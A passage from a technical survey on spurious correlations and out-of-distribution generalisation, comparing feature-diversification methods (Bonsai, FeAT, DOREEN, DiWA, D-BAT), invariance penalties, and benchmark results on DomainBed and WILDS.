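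*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP still improves accuracy on the target data but substantially lowers OOD accuracy. To limit this loss, its method makes the features of different images shift in similar ways, which preserves their relative positions. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes other remedies, such as penalising changes to the weights or averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) breaks CLIP's features into recognisable concepts and restricts fine-tuning to adjusting them, so the model can, for example, give more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint" without overwriting either.

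Language models also follow shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) examined classifiers fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). Changing the number of words the two sentences shared lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that large language models associate sentence structures with particular topics, though it did not test reasoning models.

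In these cases it is hard to tell whether the model lacks a better feature or has one and does not use it. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes an experiment that is easier to interpret, in which a language model fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose classified new text by language, not by whether it was code. A general language model almost certainly represents the difference between code and prose, so the problem is probably that fine-tuning taught it to use language instead. Both rules fit every training example, so the training data could not have corrected this.

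### Which part is the bottleneck?

The classifier is more likely to be the bottleneck when pre-training has supplied the useful features, or when some training examples contradict the shortcut. In either case, a small set of balanced or target-domain data can improve performance substantially. Without such data, the classifier may not use the features the model has already learned.

The features are more likely to be the problem when a network starts from random weights, the shortcut fits every training example, and the useful feature is much harder to learn. They can also be the problem when a new domain changes irrelevant features that share neurons with useful ones, or when fine-tuning has damaged the pre-trained features.

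The features may need retraining as well as the last layer. ImageNet networks tend to recognise objects by texture, and Kirichenko and colleagues tried to correct this by training on images whose original textures had been replaced. On test images where shape and texture matched different objects, retraining only the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network raised it to 81.4%.

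## Does learning diverse features before imposing invariance help?

Learning diverse features first makes invariance penalties work better on Coloured MNIST. On real datasets, most of the gains are small or within the noise, and an ordinary classifier often benefits as much from the diverse features as one trained with a penalty.

The first stage of this two-stage approach ignores invariance and learns as many predictive features as possible, including spurious ones. The second fits a classifier to those features with an invariance penalty such as IRMv1 or V-REx, usually with the featuriser frozen. A strong penalty can stop an untrained network from learning anything. Learning the features first avoids this problem because the second stage only has to select among them. Three algorithms for the first stage, Bonsai, FeAT and DOREEN, differ in how they get a network to learn more than the easiest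 feature.

### Bonsai: learning from earlier mistakes

Zhang and colleagues, who described rich features as a palette, named their algorithm after the trimming of miniature trees, because it holds back features that a network would otherwise learn again. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM and stop when it begins to overfit.
2. Divide the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
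3. Train a new network from random weights to minimise the larger of its average losses on the two groups.
4. For each further round, divide the examples again according to the newest network, add the new groups to the old ones and repeat step 3.
5. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, a technique called distillation. It has a single featuriser and a separate linear classifier for each earlier network.

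The second stage then uses the final featuriser.

Coloured MNIST shows why step 3 finds a new feature. If the first network follows colour, then colour matches the label on every image in the first group and on none in the second, so another network that followed colour would be wrong on the whole second group. A network that followed digit class would be wrong on only 25% of the images in each group. No rule based on these two features has a lower error rate on its worse group.

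### FeAT: one network, several rounds

Chen and colleagues divide the examples in the same way, but their algorithm, feature augmented training (FeAT), keeps one featuriser φ throughout. In round k it adds a new classifier wₖ and minimises

(largest loss of wₖ∘φ on any unlearned group) + λ × Σᵢ (loss of wᵢ∘φ on learned group i).

The unlearned groups are the full training set and the examples that each earlier round got wrong. Learned group i holds the examples that round i got right. The loss on this group uses round i's classifier, so it rises if the featuriser no longer extracts the features that classifier relied on. FeAT therefore needs no distillation. The experiments use a lighter version that stores only the latest groups and classifier. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, FeAT took 101 minutes to train, compared with 215 for Bonsai and 56 for ERM.

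The number of rounds matters a great deal. These are the results on Coloured MNIST, in per cent:

| Round | Training accuracy | Accuracy on previously learned examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.08 | – | 11.08 |
| 2 | 71.87 | 88.11 | 70.64 |
| 3 | 84.93 | 43.82 | 10.07 |

The network seems to learn colour, then the digit, then colour again. The images that the second round gets wrong are mostly those whose digit class does not match the label, and colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of them. The third round therefore undoes the second, although the network might still represent the digit in a form that a new classifier could use.

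FeAT stops when training accuracy and accuracy on the learned examples add up to less than 130%. The sum in the third round is 128.8%, so the algorithm rejects that round. Chen and colleagues also tested the altered Coloured MNIST in which the digit is more reliable than colour. Test accuracy over four rounds was 73.5%, 17.3%, 85.4% and 12.5%. The third round, which was the best, had a sum of 134.1%. A threshold of 128% would have kept the bad round on the first dataset, and a threshold of 135% would have rejected the best round on the second.

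### DOREEN: a penalty on similar features

Leng and colleagues propose DOREEN, which trains several networks at once and doesn't depend on their mistakes. With two networks, each training step does the following:

1. Compute the ordinary loss of each network.
2. Pass a small random sample of training inputs through both featurisers.
3. Measure the similarity of every pair of features, both within each network and between the two.
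4. Update both networks to reduce their ordinary losses and the similarity of their features.

The final featuriser joins the two sets of features into one longer list.

The diversity term uses the determinant of the similarity matrix. For two features with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical features and 1 for completely different ones. The printed formula adds this determinant to the loss, which would favor duplicate features, so the sign must be a misprint. The trained features have high Vendi Scores, which suggests that the experiments used the correct sign.

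Leng and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the second network learn a new feature. Suppose the first network's features give a loss of 0.1 and a different feature gives 0.5. Copying a feature from the first network lowers the second network's loss by at most 0.4 compared with using the different feature, so a penalty above 0.4 per copy makes the different feature the better choice. In the proof, the penalty applies only to exact copies. A real network could learn a slightly altered copy, but the similarity measure used in practice penalises those too.

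### Results on Coloured MNIST

The next table gives test accuracy (%) with frozen features, and standard deviations over ten runs. The ideal here is a network trained without the colour signal, which reaches 71.97%.

| Features | Ordinary classifier | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.40 ± 0.32 | 59.81 ± 4.46 | 65.96 ± 1.29 |
| Bonsai | 11.21 ± 0.49 | 70.28 ± 0.72 | 70.31 ± 0.66 |
| FeAT | 17.27 ± 2.55 | 70.57 ± 0.68 | 70.82 ± 0.59 |
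| DOREEN | 17.65 ± 4.60 | 69.18 ± 0.87 | 69.61 ± 0.75 |

Rich features raise IRMv1's accuracy by about 10 points, to near the ideal. They help little without an invariance penalty, because an ordinary classifier still relies on colour.

The comparison overstates the benefit, however, because freezing puts ERM at a disadvantage. When Chen and colleagues let IRMv1 change the ERM featuriser, it reached 67.3%, about 3 points below FeAT. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, IRMv1 scored 68.9% after ERM pre-training of the best length and 69.9% on frozen Bonsai features. Other penalties gained more, with IGA rising from 50.7% to 70.0% and CLOvE from 63.7% to 68.4%. Bonsai also removes the need to guess how long to pre-train, though researchers still have to choose the number of rounds.

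Zhang and colleagues tested predict then interpolate, a method that looks for the second-easiest feature, which in Coloured MNIST is the digit. It scored 70.9% on the original dataset but 51.0% on a version where the digit is more predictive than colour. V-REx on frozen Bonsai features, which keeps both features and selects later instead of assuming which one will be right, was much safer. It scored 69.9% and 84.0% on the same two datasets.

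### When the shortcut has no exceptions

Bonsai and FeAT both need examples that the first network gets wrong. Leng and colleagues built a version of Coloured MNIST without any such examples. In both training domains, the digit matches the label 90% of the time and the colour always matches it. Bonsai therefore could not run, and FeAT reduced to ordinary training. With IRMv1, test accuracy was 48.75% ± 2.60 for ERM features, 48.88% ± 2.67 for FeAT and 56.21% ± 3.21 for DOREEN.

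DOREEN's gain over ten runs is larger than chance would explain, but its score is still close to guessing, while the digit rule would give 90%. According to Leng and colleagues' supplement, no penalty could find the digit from the training data, so they fitted these classifiers with data from the test distribution. The scores therefore measure what the features contain, not domain generalisation. The 56.66% they report with V-REx is also the best score from 36 combinations of settings, the lowest of which was 54.2%.

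No second stage could have succeeded here using only the training domains, since colour was perfectly reliable in both. Zhang and colleagues discuss the same case and conclude that further rounds are unnecessary, because the first network's features are already invariant across the training domains and predict perfectly. Colour meets both conditions in this dataset, even though it is the wrong feature to rely on.

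Even if the shortcut has exceptions, a richer featuriser can make the second stage harder. In the earlier cow and camel example, IRM rejects the greenness of the ground on its own. If the featuriser also records the brightness of the sky, IRM can use the sum of the two features, which fails in the new domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for linear models implies that each extra spurious dimension the first stage learns can require another training domain.

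### Results on real data

Zhang and colleagues tested Bonsai on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. They chose hyperparameters using held-out images from the training hospitals and ran each method five times.

| Features | Ordinary classifier | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 69.1 ± 8.1 |
| Bonsai, two rounds, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 77.9 ± 2.7 |
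| Bonsai, three rounds, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 72.7 ± 5.4 |

Two rounds raised accuracy by about 10 points and made the results much less variable. The ordinary classifier did just as well, so the invariance penalty contributed nothing to these improvements. The combined features from the first two rounds did better than either network alone, which scored 66.6% and 73.2%. The third network scored only 61.8%, and adding its features made the result worse.

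The gain did not carry over to Chen and colleagues' training settings, where ordinary training scored 74.0% starting from Bonsai features and 74.3% without them.

Camelyon17 belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts. Chen and colleagues tested FeAT on six of these datasets, with ten runs for Camelyon17 and three for each of the others.

| Dataset and measure | ERM features, ordinary classifier | FeAT features, ordinary classifier | ERM features, IRMv1 | FeAT features, IRMv1 |
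|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 74.30 ± 5.96 | 77.80 ± 2.48 | 75.68 ± 7.41 | 77.97 ± 3.09 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), worst group | 55.53 ± 1.78 | 68.11 ± 2.27 | 68.84 ± 0.95 | 70.33 ± 1.14 |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst region | 33.58 ± 1.02 | 33.13 ± 0.78 | 33.45 ± 1.07 | 34.04 ± 0.70 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 28.22 ± 0.78 | 28.47 ± 0.67 | 28.76 ± 0.45 | 29.66 ± 1.52 |
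| Amazon (product ratings), 10th-percentile reviewer | 51.11 ± 0.63 | 52.89 ± 0.63 | 52.00 ± 0.00 | 52.89 ± 0.63 |
| RxRx1 (cell images), average accuracy | 30.21 ± 0.09 | 30.66 ± 0.42 | 30.10 ± 0.05 | 29.99 ± 0.19 |

With three runs per method, a difference must be roughly three times its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only two gains in the table are, those on CivilComments and Amazon with an ordinary classifier, and none of the gains with IRMv1 is. Amazon scores move in steps of 1.33 points, so FeAT's gain of 0.89 with IRMv1 means that two of the three runs scored one step higher. With GroupDRO, FeAT also has a clear gain on CivilComments, from 69.50% ± 0.15 to 71.29% ± 0.46.

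The large gain on CivilComments probably does not come from new features. When Chen and colleagues fitted a new last layer on data without the spurious correlation, ERM and FeAT features both scored 77.34%. The ERM network therefore seems to have learned equally useful features but relied on spurious ones instead. IRMv1 also fixed most of the problem without FeAT, raising accuracy from 55.53% to 68.84%.

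Leng and colleagues tested DOREEN on three of the datasets, with the same numbers of runs. "New last layer" again means a classifier fitted to data that would be unavailable in domain generalisation. For Camelyon17, this data includes images from the test hospital, which explains the high scores.

| Dataset | Classifier | ERM features | FeAT features | DOREEN features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | New last layer | 95.14 ± 1.96 | 95.28 ± 0.19 | 96.90 ± 0.10 |
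| Camelyon17 | V-REx | 71.60 ± 7.88 | 75.12 ± 6.55 | 78.00 ± 6.54 |
| Camelyon17 | GroupDRO | 76.09 ± 6.46 | 80.41 ± 3.30 | 81.69 ± 4.72 |
| FMoW | New last layer | 41.96 ± 1.90 | 43.54 ± 1.26 | 45.06 ± 1.78 |
| FMoW | V-REx | 33.06 ± 0.46 | 34.00 ± 0.71 | 34.63 ± 1.44 |
| FMoW | GroupDRO | 33.03 ± 0.52 | 33.55 ± 1.67 | 34.34 ± 0.37 |
| iWildCam | New last layer | 23.15 ± 0.24 | 23.54 ± 0.52 | 24.41 ± 0.46 |
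| iWildCam | V-REx | 28.82 ± 0.47 | 29.48 ± 1.94 | 30.51 ± 0.70 |
| iWildCam | GroupDRO | 28.51 ± 0.58 | 28.38 ± 1.32 | 30.16 ± 0.97 |

The FeAT column uses Chen and colleagues' own figures. Leng and colleagues report FMoW scores of 33.17 for FeAT with V-REx and 34.04 for FeAT with GroupDRO, but in the original table those are the scores for Bonsai with V-REx and FeAT with IRMv1.

DOREEN beats ERM features in all nine rows, and the gain exceeds the noise in five: FMoW with GroupDRO, iWildCam with a new last layer and with V-REx, and Camelyon17 with a new last layer and, narrowly, with GroupDRO. Its lead over FeAT is clear only for the new last layer on Camelyon17. DOREEN uses features from two networks, and the WILDS experiments don't compare it with a pair of ordinary networks, so some or all of the gain could come from the second network rather than the diversity penalty.

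### Does diversity cause the better accuracy?

Leng and colleagues argue that diversity is the main difference between rich features and those that ERM learns. They trained a network on Coloured MNIST with ERM for 1,000 epochs. Every five epochs, they measured the diversity of its features with the Vendi Score, froze the featuriser and fitted a classifier with V-REx. After the network moved away from its random starting weights, diversity and test accuracy rose together briefly, then declined for the rest of training.

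This is a correlation, and training time could explain both curves. A network that trains for longer also memorises more images, which weakens V-REx's penalty. Leng and colleagues also counted the features that tracked shape or colour. The counts soon levelled off, while the features within each group became more alike. Duplicating a digit feature does not remove information about the digit, so redundancy alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy.

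DOREEN provides better evidence of a causal effect because it changes diversity directly, and both diversity and accuracy then stay high for much longer. Two joined ERM networks with different random starts scored 65.41% ± 1.52 with V-REx, while DOREEN scored 69.61% ± 0.75 with the same number of features, so both the penalty and the second network mattered on this dataset. A single wider network with the same diversity penalty reached 68.79% ± 1.42, so most of the gain did not require a second network. But the penalty might work by slowing memorisation, which the experiments did not hold constant.

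### Ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble averages the predictions of models that differ because they were trained separately. Weight averaging merges the models into one network, so a prediction takes no more computation than with a single model. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) propose a version called DiWA, which fine-tunes many copies of the same pre-trained network with different learning rates, image alterations and other settings, then averages their weights. The developer can include every copy or add them one at a time, keeping each only if validation accuracy does not fall. The copies need a shared starting point and fairly similar settings, because averaging very different networks usually doesn't work.

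For M models and squared loss, the expected error in a new domain is approximately

bias² + variance/M + (M − 1)/M × covariance.

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much one run's prediction differs from that average, and covariance measures how much two runs deviate from it in the same direction. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.4, averaging 20 models reduces the combined contribution of these two terms to the error from 1 to 0.43. If all the models make the same predictions, the covariance is also 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the error. Another error term grows as the models' weights move apart, so DiWA needs models that predict differently but have compatible weights.

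Averaging models reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Ramé and colleagues show that variance grows when the inputs look different in the new domain, and that bias grows when the relation between inputs and labels changes. DiWA should therefore help when the domain changes from photographs to sketches, but not on Coloured MNIST, where averaging 20 models that rely on colour gives a model that still relies on it. Their experiments confirm that DiWA fails on Coloured MNIST.

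Leng and colleagues instead used DiWA for the first stage, then fitted a V-REx classifier to the averaged network's features. The classifier scored 59.01% ± 3.97 on Coloured MNIST, below the score for ordinary ERM features. This may not have been a fair test, because they describe DiWA as relying on random initialisation, but it requires the networks being averaged to share an initialisation.

### Models trained to disagree

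Two other methods use unlabelled data from outside the training distribution to diversify predictions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduces DivDis, which trains several classifiers on a shared featuriser. Each classifier fits the labelled data, while an extra loss makes their predictions on the unlabelled data statistically independent. Another loss term keeps the proportions of predicted classes realistic. The developer then labels a few of the images on which the classifiers disagree most and keeps the classifier that gets the most of them right.

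Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another with a method called D-BAT. The first uses ERM. The second also fits the training labels but minimises

−log(p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0))

on the unlabelled data, where p₁(0) is the first model's probability for class 0. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models choose different classes, so the loss is lowest when they always disagree.

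Benoit and colleagues show that D-BAT and DivDis each suit a particular kind of unlabelled data. Suppose the first model follows colour and the second should follow the digit, which always matches the label. If colour predicts the wrong label on every unlabelled image, the two rules always disagree, which D-BAT rewards. If colour is right half the time, the rules are independent, which DivDis rewards. Each loss pushes the second model away from the digit rule in the other case.

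The same pattern appeared in experiments on images that join a digit to a car or truck. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always wrong on the unlabelled data, and DivDis did best when it was right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these settings. Both methods fell to chance as the shortcut became fully reliable on the unlabelled data. A developer without labels for those data would not know which case applied.

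A second model can also differ from the first by using another shortcut. Which rule it learns depends on the combination of architecture and unlabelled data. With the training data fixed, Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made a simple network generalise but left a ResNet-18, a standard image network, at chance, or data that did the reverse. In these experiments they assumed the best model would always be selected, so the failures occurred because none of the models had learned the right rule.

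A comparison by Leng and colleagues supports adding an invariance penalty after diverse features have been learned. They tested an earlier method that trains many classifiers on shared features and makes them respond to different parts of the input. Choosing one of these classifiers, even using data from the test distribution, gave 11.49% accuracy on Coloured MNIST. Discarding them all and fitting a new classifier to the same features with the V-REx penalty gave 65.30%. The features contained information about the digit, but none of the original classifiers relied on it enough.

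### Invariance of what?

The second stage has to compare how features predict the label, not just how they are arranged. In a September 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues show this for maximal coding rate reduction, an objective that spreads features out but barely distinguishes a stable feature from a nearly perfect shortcut. They also ask whether comparing training domains would distinguish the two.

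They modelled their constraint on IRM, but instead of a shared classifier it requires one linear transformation of the features to maximise the coding objective in every domain. An encoder that uses only the shortcut satisfies this exactly, however much the shortcut's reliability varies. If the shortcut disagrees with the label with probability δ, its score falls short of the maximum by

½ log(1 + a²δ(1 − δ)/(1 + a)),

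where a depends on the chosen coding precision. Swapping δ and 1 − δ leaves this unchanged. With a = 4, the maximum is 0.294, and a shortcut that is right 99% of the time scores 0.278. One that is wrong 99% of the time also scores 0.278, because the objective rewards classes for pointing in different directions without fixing which direction belongs to which label. A classifier fitted in training does depend on that assignment, so it goes from 1% error to 99%.

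IRM's original constraint would reject this shortcut if its reliability differed between the training domains. The result therefore counts against imposing invariance on the coding objective, not against a second stage that compares predictions. It also doesn't show that training would select the shortcut. When the shortcut is imperfect, the highest-scoring encoder still uses the stable feature, and the proof concerns encoders that score nearly as high.

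Zhou and colleagues find that if the share of each label stays the same and the distribution of features within each class changes little between domains, the error of any fixed classifier can change only a little. Alignment within classes aims to keep these feature distributions similar across domains, but features can be spread out without having this property.

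## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

Invariance methods do not reliably beat ordinary training (ERM) on standard benchmarks. In a 2026 comparison on four image datasets, the average accuracy of five established methods ranged from one percentage point above ERM to almost nine points below it. A newer method did better, but part of its lead came from a different architecture. Researchers disagree about whether these benchmarks can show the benefit of removing a shortcut, because many of the shortcuts may still work in the test domain.

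### How DomainBed and WILDS work

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because earlier studies used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing a model, which made their scores hard to compare. DomainBed puts every method through the same procedure on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time. On PACS, for example, the score is the average of the accuracies on the four styles, each held out in turn. Every method also gets the same hyperparameter tuning budget, so that new methods are not tuned more carefully than the ERM baseline.

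Tuning produces many models, and DomainBed has three rules for choosing one. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains. Test-domain validation uses labelled data from the test domain, which a developer would not have, so it only indicates what a method could achieve with ideal tuning.

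The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose the candidates on Coloured MNIST are a model that follows colour and one that follows the digit class:

| Selection rule | Score of the colour model | Score of the digit model | Chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Test-domain validation | 10% | 75% | Digit |

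Both realistic selection rules pick the model that fails, so even a training method that can find the digit rule is of little use here without another way to recognise it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

WILDS sets aside separate domains for choosing a model. Camelyon17, for example, uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for choosing the model and a fifth for the final test. Some other WILDS datasets have a different kind of shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) classifies the shift in CivilComments as a subpopulation shift, in which a shortcut works for a majority group but fails for a minority. FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, has both a subpopulation shift and a change of domain.

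A separate validation domain helps only if it resembles the test domain. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan and colleagues measured the correlation between accuracy on the two domains during training. On their version of Coloured MNIST, it ranged from 0.98 for one alignment method to 0.31 for DANN. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the validation hospital was almost uncorrelated with accuracy at the test hospital.

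### The first results

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on DomainBed in 2020 and found that none clearly beat well-tuned ERM. Their ERM network also had a higher average accuracy than the best published competitor on each dataset. Some earlier gains therefore probably came from comparisons with weak baselines.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the original WILDS study among those that found no method consistently better than ERM.

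*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2022), a larger study covering 19 methods and more than 85,000 trained models, reached a more positive conclusion about progress in general. It reports large improvements over a standard ERM baseline in many cases, particularly from pre-training and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The best method differed between datasets and types of shift. These results are compatible with DomainBed's because neither pre-training nor augmentation requires an invariance penalty.

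*OoD-Bench* (Ye et al., 2022) offers a reason why no method wins everywhere. It measured two kinds of distribution shift and found that one or the other dominates each benchmark. Methods that did well on one kind had limitations on the other. A method's average score over a suite can therefore depend on how many datasets of each kind the suite contains.

### The comparison in 2026

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, who proposed the mixture-of-experts method MESSI, compared it with older methods on four DomainBed datasets. They used training-domain validation with 20% of each training domain held out, and averaged over three runs. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and DeiT-S is a slightly smaller transformer. GMoE is a mixture of experts without an invariance penalty. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

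| Method | Network | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 60.8 |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 58.1 |
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| DANN | ResNet-50 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 31.6 | 52.2 |
| MMD | ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 60.1 | 42.2 | 20.5 | 51.1 |
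| ERM | DeiT-S | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| GMoE | DeiT-S | 87.3 | 73.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
| MESSI | DeiT-S | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 66.2 |

Fishr is the only established invariance method that beats ERM on the same network. Its advantage comes from PACS and Office-Home, and on the other two datasets it is at most 0.2 points ahead. Replacing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S raises ERM's average by 2.1 points, twice Fishr's gain, but lowers its accuracy on TerraIncognita by 5.2 points.

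The low scores for IRM, DANN and MMD warrant more caution. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues describe their baselines as "reported or reproduced" without saying which results they copied and which they reran. Only the variants of their own architecture are certainly new runs. The methods may therefore have had unequal tuning budgets, the problem DomainBed was meant to solve.

Scores from other studies suggest that this matters. On TerraIncognita, Vuong and colleagues reported 46.7% for DANN and 46.1% for ERM. The 2026 table has a similar score for ERM, 47.2%, but only 38.1% for DANN. The two DANN scores differ by 8.6 points, almost as much as the 9.1 points between DANN and ERM in the 2026 table.

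IRM's results vary too. On DomainNet, it beat ERM by about 2 points when Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it only to the last layer of an ERM network, but it is 11 points behind ERM in the 2026 table. The difference fits the evidence that a penalty does the most damage while the network is still learning its features, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

MESSI averages 4.3 points higher than ERM on the same DeiT-S network, the largest advantage of any invariance method in the comparison. GMoE achieves about half that gain without a penalty. On PACS, MESSI leads ERM by 4.7 points, but its architecture leads by 2.9 when trained on the classification loss alone. The other three datasets have no such control, so it is unclear how much of MESSI's lead on them comes from alignment.

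The averages also hide losses to ERM on individual test domains. On TerraIncognita, MESSI has the highest average in the table, but the ResNet-50 trained with ERM beats it at two of the four camera locations, by 42.5% to 38.3% and by 57.9% to 56.7%.

On iWildCam, MESSI beats OMoE, another mixture of experts, by 5.2 points on unseen cameras and by 3.9 points on new images from the training cameras. Most of the gain on unseen cameras therefore seems to come from recognising animals better in general. Both methods still do much worse on unseen cameras than on familiar ones, by 18.0 points for MESSI and 19.3 for OMoE.

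The evidence that an invariance penalty helps on other WILDS datasets is mostly weak. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on six datasets, IRMv1 on frozen ERM features clearly beat an ordinary classifier only on CivilComments.

### Where the errors come from

A test score alone does not reveal why a method fails. Galstyan and colleagues therefore split the error in an unseen domain into four parts. They freeze the featuriser and fit new linear classifiers to its features, much as in last-layer retraining. Suppose a model that detects tumours gives these results:

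| Classifier and data | Error | Increase | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, training hospitals | 5% | 5 points | The model has not fitted its training data |
| Classifier fitted to the new hospital, tested there | 12% | 7 points | The features separate the classes less well in the new hospital |
| One classifier fitted to all hospitals, tested at the new one | 15% | 3 points | The new hospital needs a different classifier from the others |
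| Original classifier, new hospital | 30% | 15 points | A shared classifier exists, but training did not find it |

The four increases add up to the final error of 30%. In this example, half of the error comes from choosing the wrong classifier, so better features alone would not remove that half.

Galstyan and colleagues measure invariance in a similar way. They train a linear classifier to identify the domain from the features and record how far it exceeds chance, first for the training domains, then with the unseen domain included, and finally within each class. They also prove a version of the guarantee for alignment within classes. If the alignment extends to the unseen domain, a model that makes no errors on the training domains also makes none on the unseen one. But training can enforce this alignment only on the training domains.

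Their version of Coloured MNIST shows how large that difficulty can be. Each domain has its own random colours for the digits, so a colour's meaning in one domain does not carry over to another. All the methods, including ERM, produced features invariant across the training domains. But for nearly all of them, features from the unseen domain were still easy to tell apart from the rest, and the error on that domain was usually above 80%. A new classifier fitted to the unseen domain would have made almost no errors, so the features still contained the digit information, but in an arrangement that the original classifier could not use.

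One exception was a method that penalised statistical dependence between the features and the domain, measured with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). At the right penalty strength, its features were also invariant in the unseen domain, and its error was 9% in both training and test domains. A stronger penalty made the features collapse, which raised the training error.

Camelyon17 had the opposite problem. Features that were invariant across the training hospitals were about as invariant with the validation hospital included. But they separated tumours from normal tissue less well at that hospital, and this was the largest source of error for the better models. Greater invariance was not associated with lower error. Even ERM's features became more invariant during training, so the penalties were not the only cause of invariance.

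To see whether better features would help, Galstyan and colleagues took a network that had learned from ImageNet without labels, froze it and trained only a linear classifier for Camelyon17. Error rates, in per cent, were:

| Training | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network from random weights | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| ERM, frozen features | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| ERM without weight decay, frozen features | 9.7 | 7.0 |
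| GroupDRO, frozen features | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| IRM, frozen features | 14.7 | 8.1 |

The frozen features cut ERM's error at the test hospital by almost three quarters, while IRM and GroupDRO did no better than ERM on the same features. The domains were easy to tell apart in these features, so good performance in a new domain did not require invariance. But the comparison does not establish that invariance harmed the original network, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and extra training data. Galstyan and colleagues acknowledge that the causal link is unclear.

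### Accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on new data from the training domains also have higher OOD accuracy. Researchers call this accuracy on the line. More precisely, a set of models has this property if

Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)

for every model, with the same positive number a. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which spreads out the differences between very accurate models.

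Many researchers took this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. A model that relies more on a shortcut should gain accuracy in the training domain and lose it in the new one, so the line should slope downwards. If it slopes upwards, the simplest way to improve OOD accuracy is to train a better ordinary model.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that benchmarks with accuracy on the line do not contain the kind of shift that invariance methods are meant to handle. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

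Coloured MNIST would have this fault if colour matched the label 80% of the time in the test domain. Colour would be less reliable than in training but would still predict the label more accurately than the digit, so a method that removed colour would score lower than ERM.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they audited have accuracy on the line. They identified only a few as well specified, and recommended looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a spurious correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a collection of X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, but a test set in which most patients have tubes would not reveal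 this.

On CivilComments, the same team found that spurious correlations are also a problem in text. This may help explain the WILDS results, since the one dataset on which IRMv1 clearly helped is also one where a shortcut is known to fail for some groups.

### Replies and complications

One reply is that a correlation that holds across the whole test set is not spurious. The disagreement is partly about what a benchmark should represent. Average accuracy on typical new domains matters for some purposes, but a hospital may care more about accuracy in the rare domain where the shortcut fails.

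The pattern also depends on which models researchers compare. If all of them rely on a shortcut to the same degree, those that recognise shapes better will do better in both domains, so the line slopes upwards. A model without the shortcut might still beat them all in the new domain. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found downward slopes on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets, where an earlier large study had reported none. They warn that when the slope is downward, choosing a model by its accuracy on the training domains can select the wrong one.

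A downward slope does not prove that a dataset tests for shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows on synthetic and real data that noisy data and irrelevant features can also produce one. A benchmark designer who keeps only datasets with a downward slope could therefore end up with some that mainly measure sensitivity to noise.

### Failures inside the average

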